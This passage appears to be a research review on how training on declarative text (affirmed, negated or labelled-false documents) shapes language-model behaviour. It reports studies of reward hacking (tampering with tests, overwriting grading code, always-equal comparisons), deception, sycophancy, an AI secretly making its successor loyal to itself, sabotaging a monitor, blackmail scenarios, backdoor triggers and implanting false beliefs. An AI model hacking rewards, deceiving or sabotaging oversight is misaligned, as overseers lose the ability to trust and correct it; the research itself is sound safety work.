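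Another test resembles the missing countries in the teacher task. The demonstrations now all followed the charter, but they covered only five of its seven rules. For the other two rules, training on documents about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Google's Gemma 3 27B. These shifts, about 1.6 and 0.5 nats, are close to the range in the original teacher task. But some of the documents worked through examples of the two rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these documents with ones that only described the rules, the gains shrank in both models. The comparison models were trained on ordinary text instead of charter documents, so even the remaining gain could come partly from familiarity with the charter's vocabulary.

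## Does training on “the assistant never does this” reduce the behaviour?

In an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, most models reward hacked slightly less after training on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks, but they reasoned about reward more often. The researchers call this work preliminary.

A model reward hacks, for example, if it tampers with the tests that its code is supposed to pass.

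### The two sets of documents

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets from short lists of facts. Four facts in each list are counterparts.

| Subject | Affirming documents | Denying documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | To maximise its reward | To do what the user intends |
| Claude's conduct | Always reward hacks when it can | Never reward hacks |
| Anthropic's training environments | Vulnerable to reward hacking | Completely secure against it |
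| Most efficient way to get reward | Reward hacking | Following the user's intent |

The affirming list has three more facts than the denying list, all versions of the claim that a model that cares about reward will end up hacking. Partly because of them, the affirming set is larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million. The models went through their set three times, but most of the change in hacking came within the first 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably matters little. The extra facts could matter more, because they link reward to hacking and the denying set has no counterpart to them.

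Words about AI and reward hacking appear about equally often in both sets, and far more often than in Wikipedia. Neither set contains demonstrations of hacking.

The researchers trained a series of pretrained models, including S, L and XL models and a pretrained version of Claude Haiku. For the main test, a language model wrote tasks that slightly tempt the model to hack, and a criterion for judging each task. One task asks for a persuasive phone review based on the phone's specifications, and the model hacks if it exaggerates the features or plays down reported problems. The researchers included sample exchanges in the prompt, all of them honest, and told the model to think in a scratchpad hidden from oversight. Another language model then judged the answers and checked the scratchpads for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

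Some criteria are vague. An honest model could easily meet the one about "overly complex or pretentious language", so the hacking rate before training may include some honest responses.

### Less hacking, more thought about reward

The table gives the results for the two most capable models. The last two columns are in percentage points and use the formulas from the four-arm design.

| Model and measure | Before | After affirming documents | After denying documents | Shared part | Polarity part |
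|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 4.25 | 2.55 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 2.3 | 2.1 |

In XL, the affirming documents raised hacking by 4.4 points and the denying ones lowered it by 1.2. The effect shared by both sets is therefore (4.4 − 1.2)/2 = 1.6 points, and the polarity effect, which depends on whether the documents affirm or deny hacking, is (4.4 + 1.2)/2 = 2.8. Reasoning about reward rose by 6.8 points after the affirming documents and 1.7 after the denying ones, so the shared effect is 4.25 points and the polarity effect is 2.55. Polarity therefore mattered more than the shared topic of reward for the change in hacking, but less for the change in reasoning. The same is true for XL in log-odds, where the shared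 and polarity effects are 0.20 and 0.51 for hacking, and 2.13 and 0.63 for reasoning.

The shared parts should be interpreted with some caution. Haiku almost never reasoned about reward before training, so the denying documents had almost nothing to reduce. Even if they had removed such reasoning completely, the formula would still give a shared part of 2.15 points, nearly all of the 2.3 in the table. The same calculation for XL gives 3.15 of the 4.25 points. Better evidence is that XL's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.2% after training on documents about a Claude that puts the user's intent first.

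The "before" models had also had no document training of any kind, so the shared part includes any general side effects of that training. Models trained on either set of documents later earned less reward in reinforcement learning and wrote correct code less often. There was no mention-only arm, so the shared part can't be split into the effect of word exposure and the effect of a link between Claude and hacking.

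Two of the other results didn't fit the pattern. The denying documents did not reduce hacking in S, which gave off-task answers 10–15% of the time with or without the training. The affirming documents did not increase hacking in L, and the researchers don't know why. A fall of 1.2 points is small, but it's more credible because it appeared in both XL and Haiku.

### Why the two measures differ

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise in reasoning to the wording of the denying documents. Some of these discuss maximising reward at length to support the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to get it. A model that believed this might well think about reward and then do the task honestly. It would have understood the documents, so the rise in reasoning can't show whether it missed the "never". The four facts don't include a denial that Claude thinks about reward, so the denying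 set isn't really a negated arm for this measure.

Word exposure would produce much the same result. Phrases from the documents can resurface directly in a scratchpad, whereas a misleading phone review needn't contain any of them. Something like this happened in S, where the model repeated facts from the documents and the judging model misclassified this as reasoning about the task. The researchers read XL's transcripts too and concluded that the increase there was genuine.

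One could test the explanations against each other by dropping the fourth fact from the denying set. If reasoning about reward still rose, the wording of that fact couldn't be the cause.

The fall in hacking is hard to interpret because the denial comes with positive claims. Only one of the four facts is a plain denial, and any of the other three could make a model more honest even if the word "never" had no effect.

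The experiment compares two opposite descriptions of Claude, and the denial is only one line in one of them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of negation. Labelling a document as false, as the warnings around reward-hacking documents do in the *research note on negated reward hacking*, differs from denying its claim, because the text inside the warnings still affirms the claim.

### What further training removed

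The researchers then trained the Haiku models in several ways. The lightest method rewarded only the correct answer format, so it should have left the documents' effects mostly intact. After this training, the affirming documents still raised hacking and the denying ones still lowered it. The same was true of political sycophancy, in which a user describes their background and views and the model picks the political answer the user would like. The affirming documents also increased deception, but the denying ones had no effect on it.

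The most blatant hack, overwriting the function that checked the model's work, was also the rarest. The model could do this in a coding test where it could see the grading code. It tried in 0.09% of cases after training on the affirming documents, 0.02% without any documents, and 0.01% after training on the denying ones. These rates are too low for the difference between the last two to mean much.

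More realistic training, using either supervised learning on conversations or reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, removed the worst effects. Overwriting fell to about zero, and the extra deception disappeared, except that deceptive reasoning rose slightly (from 0.1% to 1.5%) in one version of the reinforcement learning. The denying documents still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more because the model trains on its own outputs, whereas in supervised learning it imitates text from elsewhere.

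That may not hold generally. In the trading-dispatcher experiments by Baines and colleagues, documents about the charter clearly affected Gemma 4 after supervised training, but affected it only weakly after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

When Hu and colleagues asked the sycophancy questions without giving the model a scratchpad, the denying documents still made sycophantic answers less likely after every version of the realistic reinforcement learning. The documents' effect on behaviour therefore doesn't depend entirely on what the model writes before it answers, which makes it less surprising that hacking and written reasoning changed in opposite directions.

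In another experiment, the researchers trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded honest and hacking solutions alike. All the models hacked more afterwards, so the documents denying that the assistant hacks did not prevent a model from learning to hack when hacking was rewarded.

### Describing good conduct

If the positive claims caused much of the denying set's effect, text about good conduct should also have a strong effect, and Tice and colleagues found that it did. Their documents show an AI in a difficult situation choosing either a good or a bad course of action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. For each of 2,671 test questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, and these made up roughly 1% of the training data.

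The earlier rates of harmful choices (45% at baseline, 51% after documents about bad conduct and 9% after documents about good conduct) are for these questions. The researchers also held back 1,503 textbook-based questions, for which they generated no documents. On those, documents about bad conduct left the rate unchanged at 40%, but documents about good conduct cut it to 6%.

These documents also contain denials. The instructions called for an explanation of why the AI would not take the other action, so the documents about good conduct often describe an AI considering and rejecting deception or power-seeking. Training on them still made harmful choices much rarer. This is good evidence against the simplest worry about priming, that any mention of bad conduct makes a model behave worse. It isn't evidence that the denials caused the improvement, because each document also describes what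 the AI did instead. Neither this study nor the one by Hu and colleagues has an arm whose documents only deny the bad conduct.

The gap between 51% and 9% makes bad examples look almost harmless, but that depends on when the model sees them.

| When the documents appeared | Harmful choices after bad conduct | Harmful choices after good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 51% | 9% |
| Only in the later, higher-quality stage | 67% | 6% |
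| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 1% |

With two options per question, random guessing would give 50%. The model trained on text about bad conduct throughout training was close to that, while the models trained on it late chose the harmful option clearly more often than chance. Most finetuning experiments resemble the late stages, since they add the documents after pretraining.

Ordinary assistant training then changed how the models ranked. Without a system prompt describing the assistant, the baseline model chose the harmful option 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the model given text about bad conduct throughout training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. The late-exposure models stayed worse than the baseline, at about 45%, and the model given text about good conduct throughout training was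 best, at 13%.

### Removing the subject altogether

Tice and colleagues trained a model without most text about AI. It made fewer harmful choices than the baseline (31% against 45%) and also did better on the textbook questions (22% against 40%). But much more than stories about bad AI had been filtered out, so these results don't on their own show that such stories had been making the model worse. The filter removed any document that mentioned large language models or an AI company, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including technical articles and a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course.

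The filtered model may also have known too little about AI to understand the questions. Its answers on personality tests were closer to random. Ignorance alone can't explain the improvement, though, because guessing would have moved the rate towards 50%, not down to 31%.

Removing mentions of the subject helped much less than adding good examples. Doing both gave 4%, compared with 9% for good examples alone, but this advantage largely disappeared after assistant training. For a developer worried about what a model learns from text about bad AI, these results favour adding descriptions of good conduct over deleting every mention of bad conduct.

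### When both kinds of document help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on 230,000 about bad conduct, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On tests with more realistic conversations, both document-trained models behaved at least as well as the third. The model trained on bad conduct scored higher than the one trained on good conduct in a test of concern for human well-being, but it did worse in a blackmail scenario. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

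OpenAI suggests that the documents made AI alignment more salient to the models, however the AI in them behaved. This would be a shared effect, like the rise in reasoning about reward, but here it improved behaviour. The third model skipped the document-training stage, so a model trained on unrelated documents would have helped to check this explanation.

### Giving reasons

Descriptions of good conduct may help partly because they include reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with demonstrations instead of declarative text. They finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a chance to do something unethical and doesn't take it. Misbehaviour in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its decision in terms of its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

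In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison by training models on documents about a specification of how an AI should behave, then on demonstrations. When the specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. The result may not carry over to denials such as "Claude never does X", which describe behaviour rather than command it. But it does suggest that a negated corpus with reasons could have quite different effects from one without.

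Descriptions of good conduct offer little protection if later training rewards or demonstrates the opposite. Tice and colleagues finetuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. It did so in all their models, including the one trained on descriptions of good conduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to change what the bad behaviour implies about the model instead of denying that the model does it. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The documents were meant to give a model that learned to hack no reason to see itself as bad, but they did not prevent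 emergent misalignment either.

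## Does labelling a claim false keep a model from learning it?

Labelling a claim false adds a warning but leaves the claim in the text. For example, a labelled Pangolin document would open with a notice that its contents are untrue, then state several times that Pangolin always answers in German.

A negated document trains the model to predict "never answers in German", while a labelled one trains it to predict the same affirmative sentences as in the affirmed arm, which may come hundreds of words after the warning. In the worked example for the four-arm design, a model that ignored the label would reply in German about 30% of the time, as it would after training on affirmed text. If it treated the label as a denial, it would do so about 18% of the time.

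### Warnings on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues labelled their synthetic documents as false and compared the effects on claims of differing plausibility. The egregious claims contradict basic knowledge. One example is that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). Subtle claims sound technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others are about recent events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

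The shortest label described the document as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarised the invented world and listed which parts were untrue. The researchers also tried a deliberately conspicuous label, which described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". They put warnings in synthetic chats as well as documents. In another condition, they told the model to pretend that the claims were true.

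| Addition to the training text | Format | Belief in egregious claims | Belief in more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Document | Weaker | Little or no change |
| "Makebelievistan" warning | Document | Weaker | No change |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Document | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Warning before the user's message | Chat | Weaker | No change |
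| Warning before the assistant's reply | Chat | Weaker, but slightly less so | No change |
| Instruction to pretend | Document | None | Much lower on one test |
| Instruction to pretend | Chat | None | None |

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the content was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or understand the warning and absorb the claim anyway. The next-token loss is compatible with both explanations, because the model is trained to predict the same affirmative sentences after the label whether or not it believes them.

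Other clues that the documents were unreliable made no difference either. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B rated the unlabelled documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones, yet it learned from them. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning. The technique then implanted claims in that model as strongly as it had without this training.

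The labels may have weakened only egregious claims because those were the hardest to implant. On most measures, the probability that the model gave the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well training worked across 24 claims.

The amount of training could also hide an effect of the label on plausible claims. With unlabelled documents, belief in these claims was high after 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept rising. If a label halved the effect of each of the 40,000 training documents, a plausible claim would still get the equivalent of 20,000 unlabelled ones, so direct questions about it might show no change. A comparison at around 5,000 documents, where belief is still forming, would be a more sensitive test.

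### Telling the model to pretend

The instruction to pretend worked best in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a chat. The researchers put the full description of the invented world in this prompt, labelled it false and instructed the model to talk as if it were true. When they tested the model without the prompt, they found that training had implanted none of the claims, not even the plausible ones.

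The same kind of instruction at the top of a document fully blocked only the egregious claims. It also substantially lowered scores on a demanding test in which the model reads a description of the true world and one of the invented world, then decides which is more likely to be real.

Slocum and colleagues think the instruction diverts learning into a role the model plays, leaving its normal, truthful behaviour unchanged. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, which is that the model can copy its answers from the claims in the system prompt, so training changes the weights less. If the prompt raises the next word's probability from 1% to 90%, the training step in the output-layer calculation shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

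This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the claims and didn't stop models from learning the plausible ones. But a chat model probably follows its system prompt more closely than a summary at the top of a document, so the claims may have been easier to predict in the chats.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide some indirect evidence for the simpler mechanism. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt, with no instruction to pretend. Afterwards, the model could still distinguish real things from invented ones nearly as well as the original model, whereas models trained on documents about a single claim without the tag had lost this ability. Putting the claim in the prompt may leave less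 for the weights to store. However, the training data also included ordinary instructions with no claim in the prompt, which would help preserve the model's normal behaviour.

### A small test with reward-hacking documents

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) prompted an informal research note based on a couple of days' work. Its author took documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making every comparison come out as equal so that any answer passes, and had a language model add warnings at the start and end. The author then finetuned one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the original documents and another on the versions with warnings.

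When asked general questions about reward hacking, both copies mentioned the described hacks far more often than the model without this training. The labels therefore didn't keep the information out, but this result is weak evidence about whether the copies believed the documents, since a model can mention a hack without accepting what a document says about it. The hacks also work in the coding tests, so a model that ignored the warning would have been right that they work.

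The author then trained all three models by reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, with two runs for each. Both document-trained models learned to cheat more than the third, by similar but variable amounts. But they mostly wrote the expected answers directly into their code and didn't use the hacks from the documents. The third model spent most of its training learning to keep its answers short and in the right format, so its failure to cheat isn't a good baseline.

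Before reinforcement learning, the author also scored the models for misaligned behaviour by averaging results from several tests. In one test, an AI can sabotage a system meant to monitor it.

| Documents | First seed | Second seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| With warnings | 0.147 | 0.073 | 0.110 |

The mean scores with and without the warnings differ by 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the experiment can't show whether the labels had any effect. The warnings appear to more than double the score on the first seed and halve it on the second. Both means are above the untrained model's 0.023. Single runs on labelled documents about two unrelated subjects gave 0.043 and 0.032, which suggests that the content of the reward-hacking documents raised the scores more than the warnings did.

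### Learning which source to believe

Models can learn to use information about a text's reliability if the training data make that information useful. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on text in which two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also repeated one of the two descriptions without naming a source. These repetitions agreed with TechNews 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment.

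The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. It had seen only the two conflicting reports about these chatbots, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the sources.

| Repetitions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews | Possible reduction in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 92% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 60% | 0 |

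The last column is a calculation of how much the model could gain by keeping track of the sources. Suppose it has narrowed an unattributed description down to the two versions it has read. If it ignores the sources, it gives each version a probability of 50%, and its expected loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If it knows that TechNews is right with probability r, it can reduce the expected loss to

−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

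At r = 0.75 this is 0.56, a reduction of 0.13. That small reduction was enough for the model to choose the more reliable source 92% of the time. At r = 0.5 there is no reduction, and the model showed little preference.

In Slocum and colleagues' training data, every document about the claim affirmed it and was labelled false. The ordinary web pages in the mix would rarely have mentioned the subject. The model could therefore hardly reduce its loss by learning that labelled text is untrue.

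This may also be why a document's apparent authority hardly mattered in another of their tests. They rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and belief in the claims was equal in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

Berglund and colleagues' result is narrower than that of the chatbot experiment described earlier, because the model only had to recall the right description. When the researchers also required it to act on the description from the more reliable source, their early results were inconclusive.

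### Tags that affect later learning

In the news-source experiment, the model learned about the sources and the chatbots at the same time. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) separated these steps to test whether a model's experience with a source changes how it later learns from that source.

They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions and answers about them. For instance, if "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Separate one-line definitions linked each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters, with one used only for correct definitions and the other only for wrong ones.

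In the next stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Both tags appeared again, but all the definitions were correct. This stage had no questions and answers, so the model could not lower its training loss by treating the tags differently.

The model nevertheless answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model's loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so it had learned to predict both sets equally well but used the reliably tagged set more when answering questions. Because the tags were random strings, the model must have learned the distinction in the first stage.

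The researchers then varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were correct. When the tags had no predictive value, the model treated definitions with either tag the same way. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers showed which definitions were correct.

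An unreliable tag didn't block learning completely. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with wrong definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false information even though the answers in its training data contradicted it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply associated the alias with the name beside it. In the four-arm design, this association would be part of the unsigned pairing.

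Another result is harder to explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This did not happen when the model trained on both stages' data together.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model was more likely to give the name after training on "is" than on "is not". But "is" had no advantage on questions that required the model to use the name, such as which country the person lived in.

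To explain the effect of the tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which training examples would change the weights. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag had gradients more similar to those of the matching questions and answers than definitions with the unreliable tag did. Training on a definition with the reliable tag would therefore improve the answers more. This resembles the carry-over between similar contexts in the output-layer calculation.

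They also tested whether the model looks up the tag when it answers. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations during questions about an alias, but it couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. This makes such a lookup unlikely, though the classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions.

The experiments used artificial data, and most used a model that is small by current standards. The effect first became noticeable in a model with about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

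### Teaching a model what a label means

A model may also need to see a label on many different claims. Slocum and colleagues trained each model on only one claim, so the label appeared with a single subject. Sutradhar and Roger varied the number of claims in their experiment with the prompt tag. They measured how often a model acted on a new false claim in the tag without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

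The tag makes the model treat a claim as true, which is the opposite of what a false label is meant to do. The training data included some documents about true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

Researchers could try to teach a model to use a "false" label in a similar way. For Pangolin, they could attach the label to false descriptions of a hundred other chatbots and add demonstrations of what those chatbots really do. The model could then predict the demonstrations better by learning that labelled descriptions are wrong. If it still answered in German after training on labelled descriptions of Pangolin, researchers could no longer plausibly explain this by saying that training gave it no reason to use the label.

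## What do the outcomes imply about recall and direct reshaping?

The negated arm appears to offer a way to choose between the two accounts. If training on denials makes a behaviour rarer, the model seems to have stored the denial and recalled it when answering, as the recall account says. If denials shift the behaviour just as affirmations do, the sentence's meaning seems to have played no part, which suggests that training reshaped the behaviour directly.

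Neither inference is valid, because training could preserve or lose the negation under either the recall or the direct reshaping account. The table shows what would happen to a model trained on "Pangolin never answers in German".

| | Training preserves the "not" | Training loses the "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model stores the denial, retrieves it and avoids German | The model stores a link between Pangolin and German, retrieves it and answers in German |
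| Direct reshaping | The weight updates make German less likely under the name Pangolin | The weight updates make German more likely under that name |
| Result | Less German | More German |

The result is the same in both rows, so the negated arm shows what training encoded but not when the model uses it. The mention-only arm has the same limit. It measures how much of the shift occurs without any claim, but that part could come from remembered passages about German cars or from a general bias towards German.

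All four combinations are plausible. A model could even store the denial intact and misread it on retrieval, since models often give the same answer to a question and its negation. The experiment with random tags may be an example of the combination that sounds least likely, a direct update that respects truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, although a classifier couldn't find the tag in the model's activations when the model answered, or even tell whether an alias had had a definition. The researchers compare the tags to "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". If that comparison holds, a sign of falsehood can weaken what a model learns from a text without the model looking up the sign later.

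In Hu and colleagues' experiments, denying documents made reward hacking slightly rarer but reasoning about reward more common. If we inferred recall whenever a behavior changed in line with the documents, we would have to conclude that the same model recalled them for one measure and not for the other.

### How far the controls shift the odds

The controls can still make one account more likely than the other. In its simplest form, direct reshaping shifts the model towards a topic in general. Affirmed and negated documents share a topic, so finetuning on either should have mostly the same effect. If the model instead recalls the whole sentence, the negation is at least available to it when it answers.

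Suppose, using invented rates, that negated text makes German rarer in 60% of models that work by recall and in 20% of models that work by direct reshaping. Someone who starts at even odds between the two should then put the probability of recall at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% if German becomes rarer, and at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33% if it doesn't. The closer the two rates are, the less the result should change that probability.

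A missing effect is also weak evidence against storage, because a model can store a fact but fail to recall it on the test. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the same statements about the capitals of invented countries. One copy had first practised on other countries' capitals in five formats, such as questions and commands, while the other had seen those capitals only in plain statements. The table shows how often each copy then gave the right capital for the new countries.

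| Prompt | Practised on statements only | Practised on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy had trained on the last three formats. Practice helped even when its content was wrong. When every country in the practice data was paired with another country's capital, average accuracy on the two formats that end in a colon was 68%, compared with 1% after practice on plain statements.

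A negated arm trained only on articles could fail in the same way when tested in a chat. The model would have stored the denial but be unable to recall it, and the result would look as if the "not" had made no difference. Giving every arm the same practice with other chatbots would reduce this risk.

### A single steering vector

The best evidence for direct reshaping is Wang and colleagues' finding that finetuning can amount to adding a steering vector. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer and left the original weights unchanged. They then compared the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens. Almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along nearly the same line.

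The researchers then replaced the adapter with a fixed vector, the average of the adapter's outputs. On the task they report in most detail, learning a numerical function, this vector still produced out-of-context generalisation, but less reliably than the adapter. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except the backdoor.

| Task | Training data | What the test asks | Where the trained vector acts |
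|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices that are always risky, or always safe | The model's own attitude to risk | Last token before the answer |
| Backdoor | Risky choices after a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor | Last token before the answer |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city to known ones | Which city it is, and facts about it | The codename |
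| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed function | What the function does | The codename |

Only the Locations task comes close to declarative text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) introduced this task, in which models were trained to complete sentences such as one giving the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. These sentences state facts, but none states the fact being tested, that City 50337 is Paris. The risk and backdoor tasks use demonstrations, the Functions task uses worked examples, and none of the four tasks includes a denial.

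Treutlein and colleagues also give a reason to think that the model works out the city during finetuning. They put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. It essentially failed on Locations, so a model that only remembered the separate distances probably couldn't combine them while answering. However, they didn't optimize the prompts, and finetuning used about 5,000 examples per city. The argument also doesn't carry over well to statements about behaviour. "Pangolin answers in German" needs no combining, so a model could use the statement as soon as it retrieved it.

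The backdoor task gave the most surprising result. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still made risky choices only when the trigger was there. Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model copies information from earlier tokens. The model turns the current token's activations into a query and compares it with a key for each earlier token. Adding a vector v changes the query by W_Q v, where W_Q is a fixed matrix, so the match with an earlier token whose key is k changes by

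(W_Q v) · k.

The change depends on k, so a constant vector can make the model copy more from the trigger when it is present and have little effect when it is absent. When the researchers restored the original queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. However, neither the vector nor the adapter led the model to report that it had a backdoor. A constant vector can therefore produce conditional behaviour, but this result isn't a case of out-of-context reasoning.

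Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe its learned behaviour without being trained to describe it. They finetuned models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

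| What they added to the model | Financial risk | Insecure code | Game with "ring" | Game with "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and swapping them produced correct descriptions only 10–22% of the time, so each vector seems to carry one behaviour rather than a general ability to self-report. Many of the questions call for a one-word answer, so a vector that only made the word "insecure" more likely would score well on them. All the training data were demonstrations, as in Wang and colleagues' risk task.

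### Opposite shifts in one model

The teacher experiment by Meinke and Evans is the main evidence against a constant push towards one gender, because the same finetuned model shifted towards female teachers for some countries and male teachers for others. In Llama-2 7B, the average shift was 1.46 nats in the described direction, so the descriptions moved predictions for the two groups of countries about 2.9 nats apart.

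One reply is that a constant vector can interact with its context, as in the backdoor task. The term (W_Q v) · k could be positive for Italy's key and negative for Spain's. Each run had only six described countries, and v has thousands of components, so some v could fit almost any assignment of signs to those countries.

Another reply is that the direction may be constant while the amount varies. The simplest adapter, which Bozoukov and colleagues used, adds (a · x) b to the activations, where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. The direction is always b, but the amount a · x depends on the input and can be negative. If b points from "male" to "female", and a · x is 2 for Italy and −2 for Spain, the same vector b moves Italy toward "female" and Spain toward "male". Wang and colleagues took the absolute values of the similarities they measured, so they would have counted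 opposite pushes along one line as a match.

Meinke and Evans's result therefore rules out a uniform push but not a single direction. But under the second reply, the adapter would have to store a sign for each country and produce it when the name appears, which is close to storing a fact and retrieving it. Testing whether the model can use the same information in other ways, for instance to name a country with few male teachers, would still distinguish the accounts.

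The training methods also differ, since Meinke and Evans updated all of Llama's weights, whereas Wang and colleagues trained only adapters. On Locations and Functions, adapters in every layer produced almost no out-of-context generalisation, but an adapter in one well-chosen layer did produce it. The restriction to one layer may partly explain why such a simple solution appeared. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and finetuning aren't equivalent in general. A block in the network takes an input x and outputs x + F(x). Steering after the block acts on the whole sum, while finetuning the block's weights changes only F(x). A vector that reproduces a finetuned behaviour is therefore one possible mechanism, and full finetuning may have worked through another.

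A larger version of the teacher experiment could test the first reply. Researchers could invent tens of thousands of towns and randomly assign each one mostly male or mostly female teachers. A constant vector with a few thousand components couldn't sort that many names correctly, so it couldn't explain the result if a model learned nearly all of them.

### Comparing the vectors from each arm

Researchers could learn more about declarative text from the steering-vector method if they combined it with the controls. They could run the affirmed, negated, mention-only and baseline models on the same prompts, none of which mentions Pangolin. They could then subtract the baseline's average activations from those of each other model, which would give one vector for each of the three. To test a vector, they could add it to the baseline model, or remove it from the model it came from, and count German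 replies under the name Pangolin.

Yoon and colleagues measured how negating a prompt changed a model's activations. They averaged this change within each benchmark, then across benchmarks, and subtracted the result from the activations on negated prompts. The proposal here is similar, but it compares different models on the same prompt.

| Intervention | Recall predicts | Direct reshaping by a constant vector predicts |
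|---|---|---|
| Add the affirmed vector to the baseline | Little change, because the baseline has no fact to retrieve | More German |
| Remove the affirmed vector from the affirmed model | German remains | German mostly disappears |
| Add the negated vector to the baseline | Little change | Less German if the update respects "not", more if it doesn't |
| Add the mention-only vector to the baseline | Little change | As much extra German as word exposure causes |

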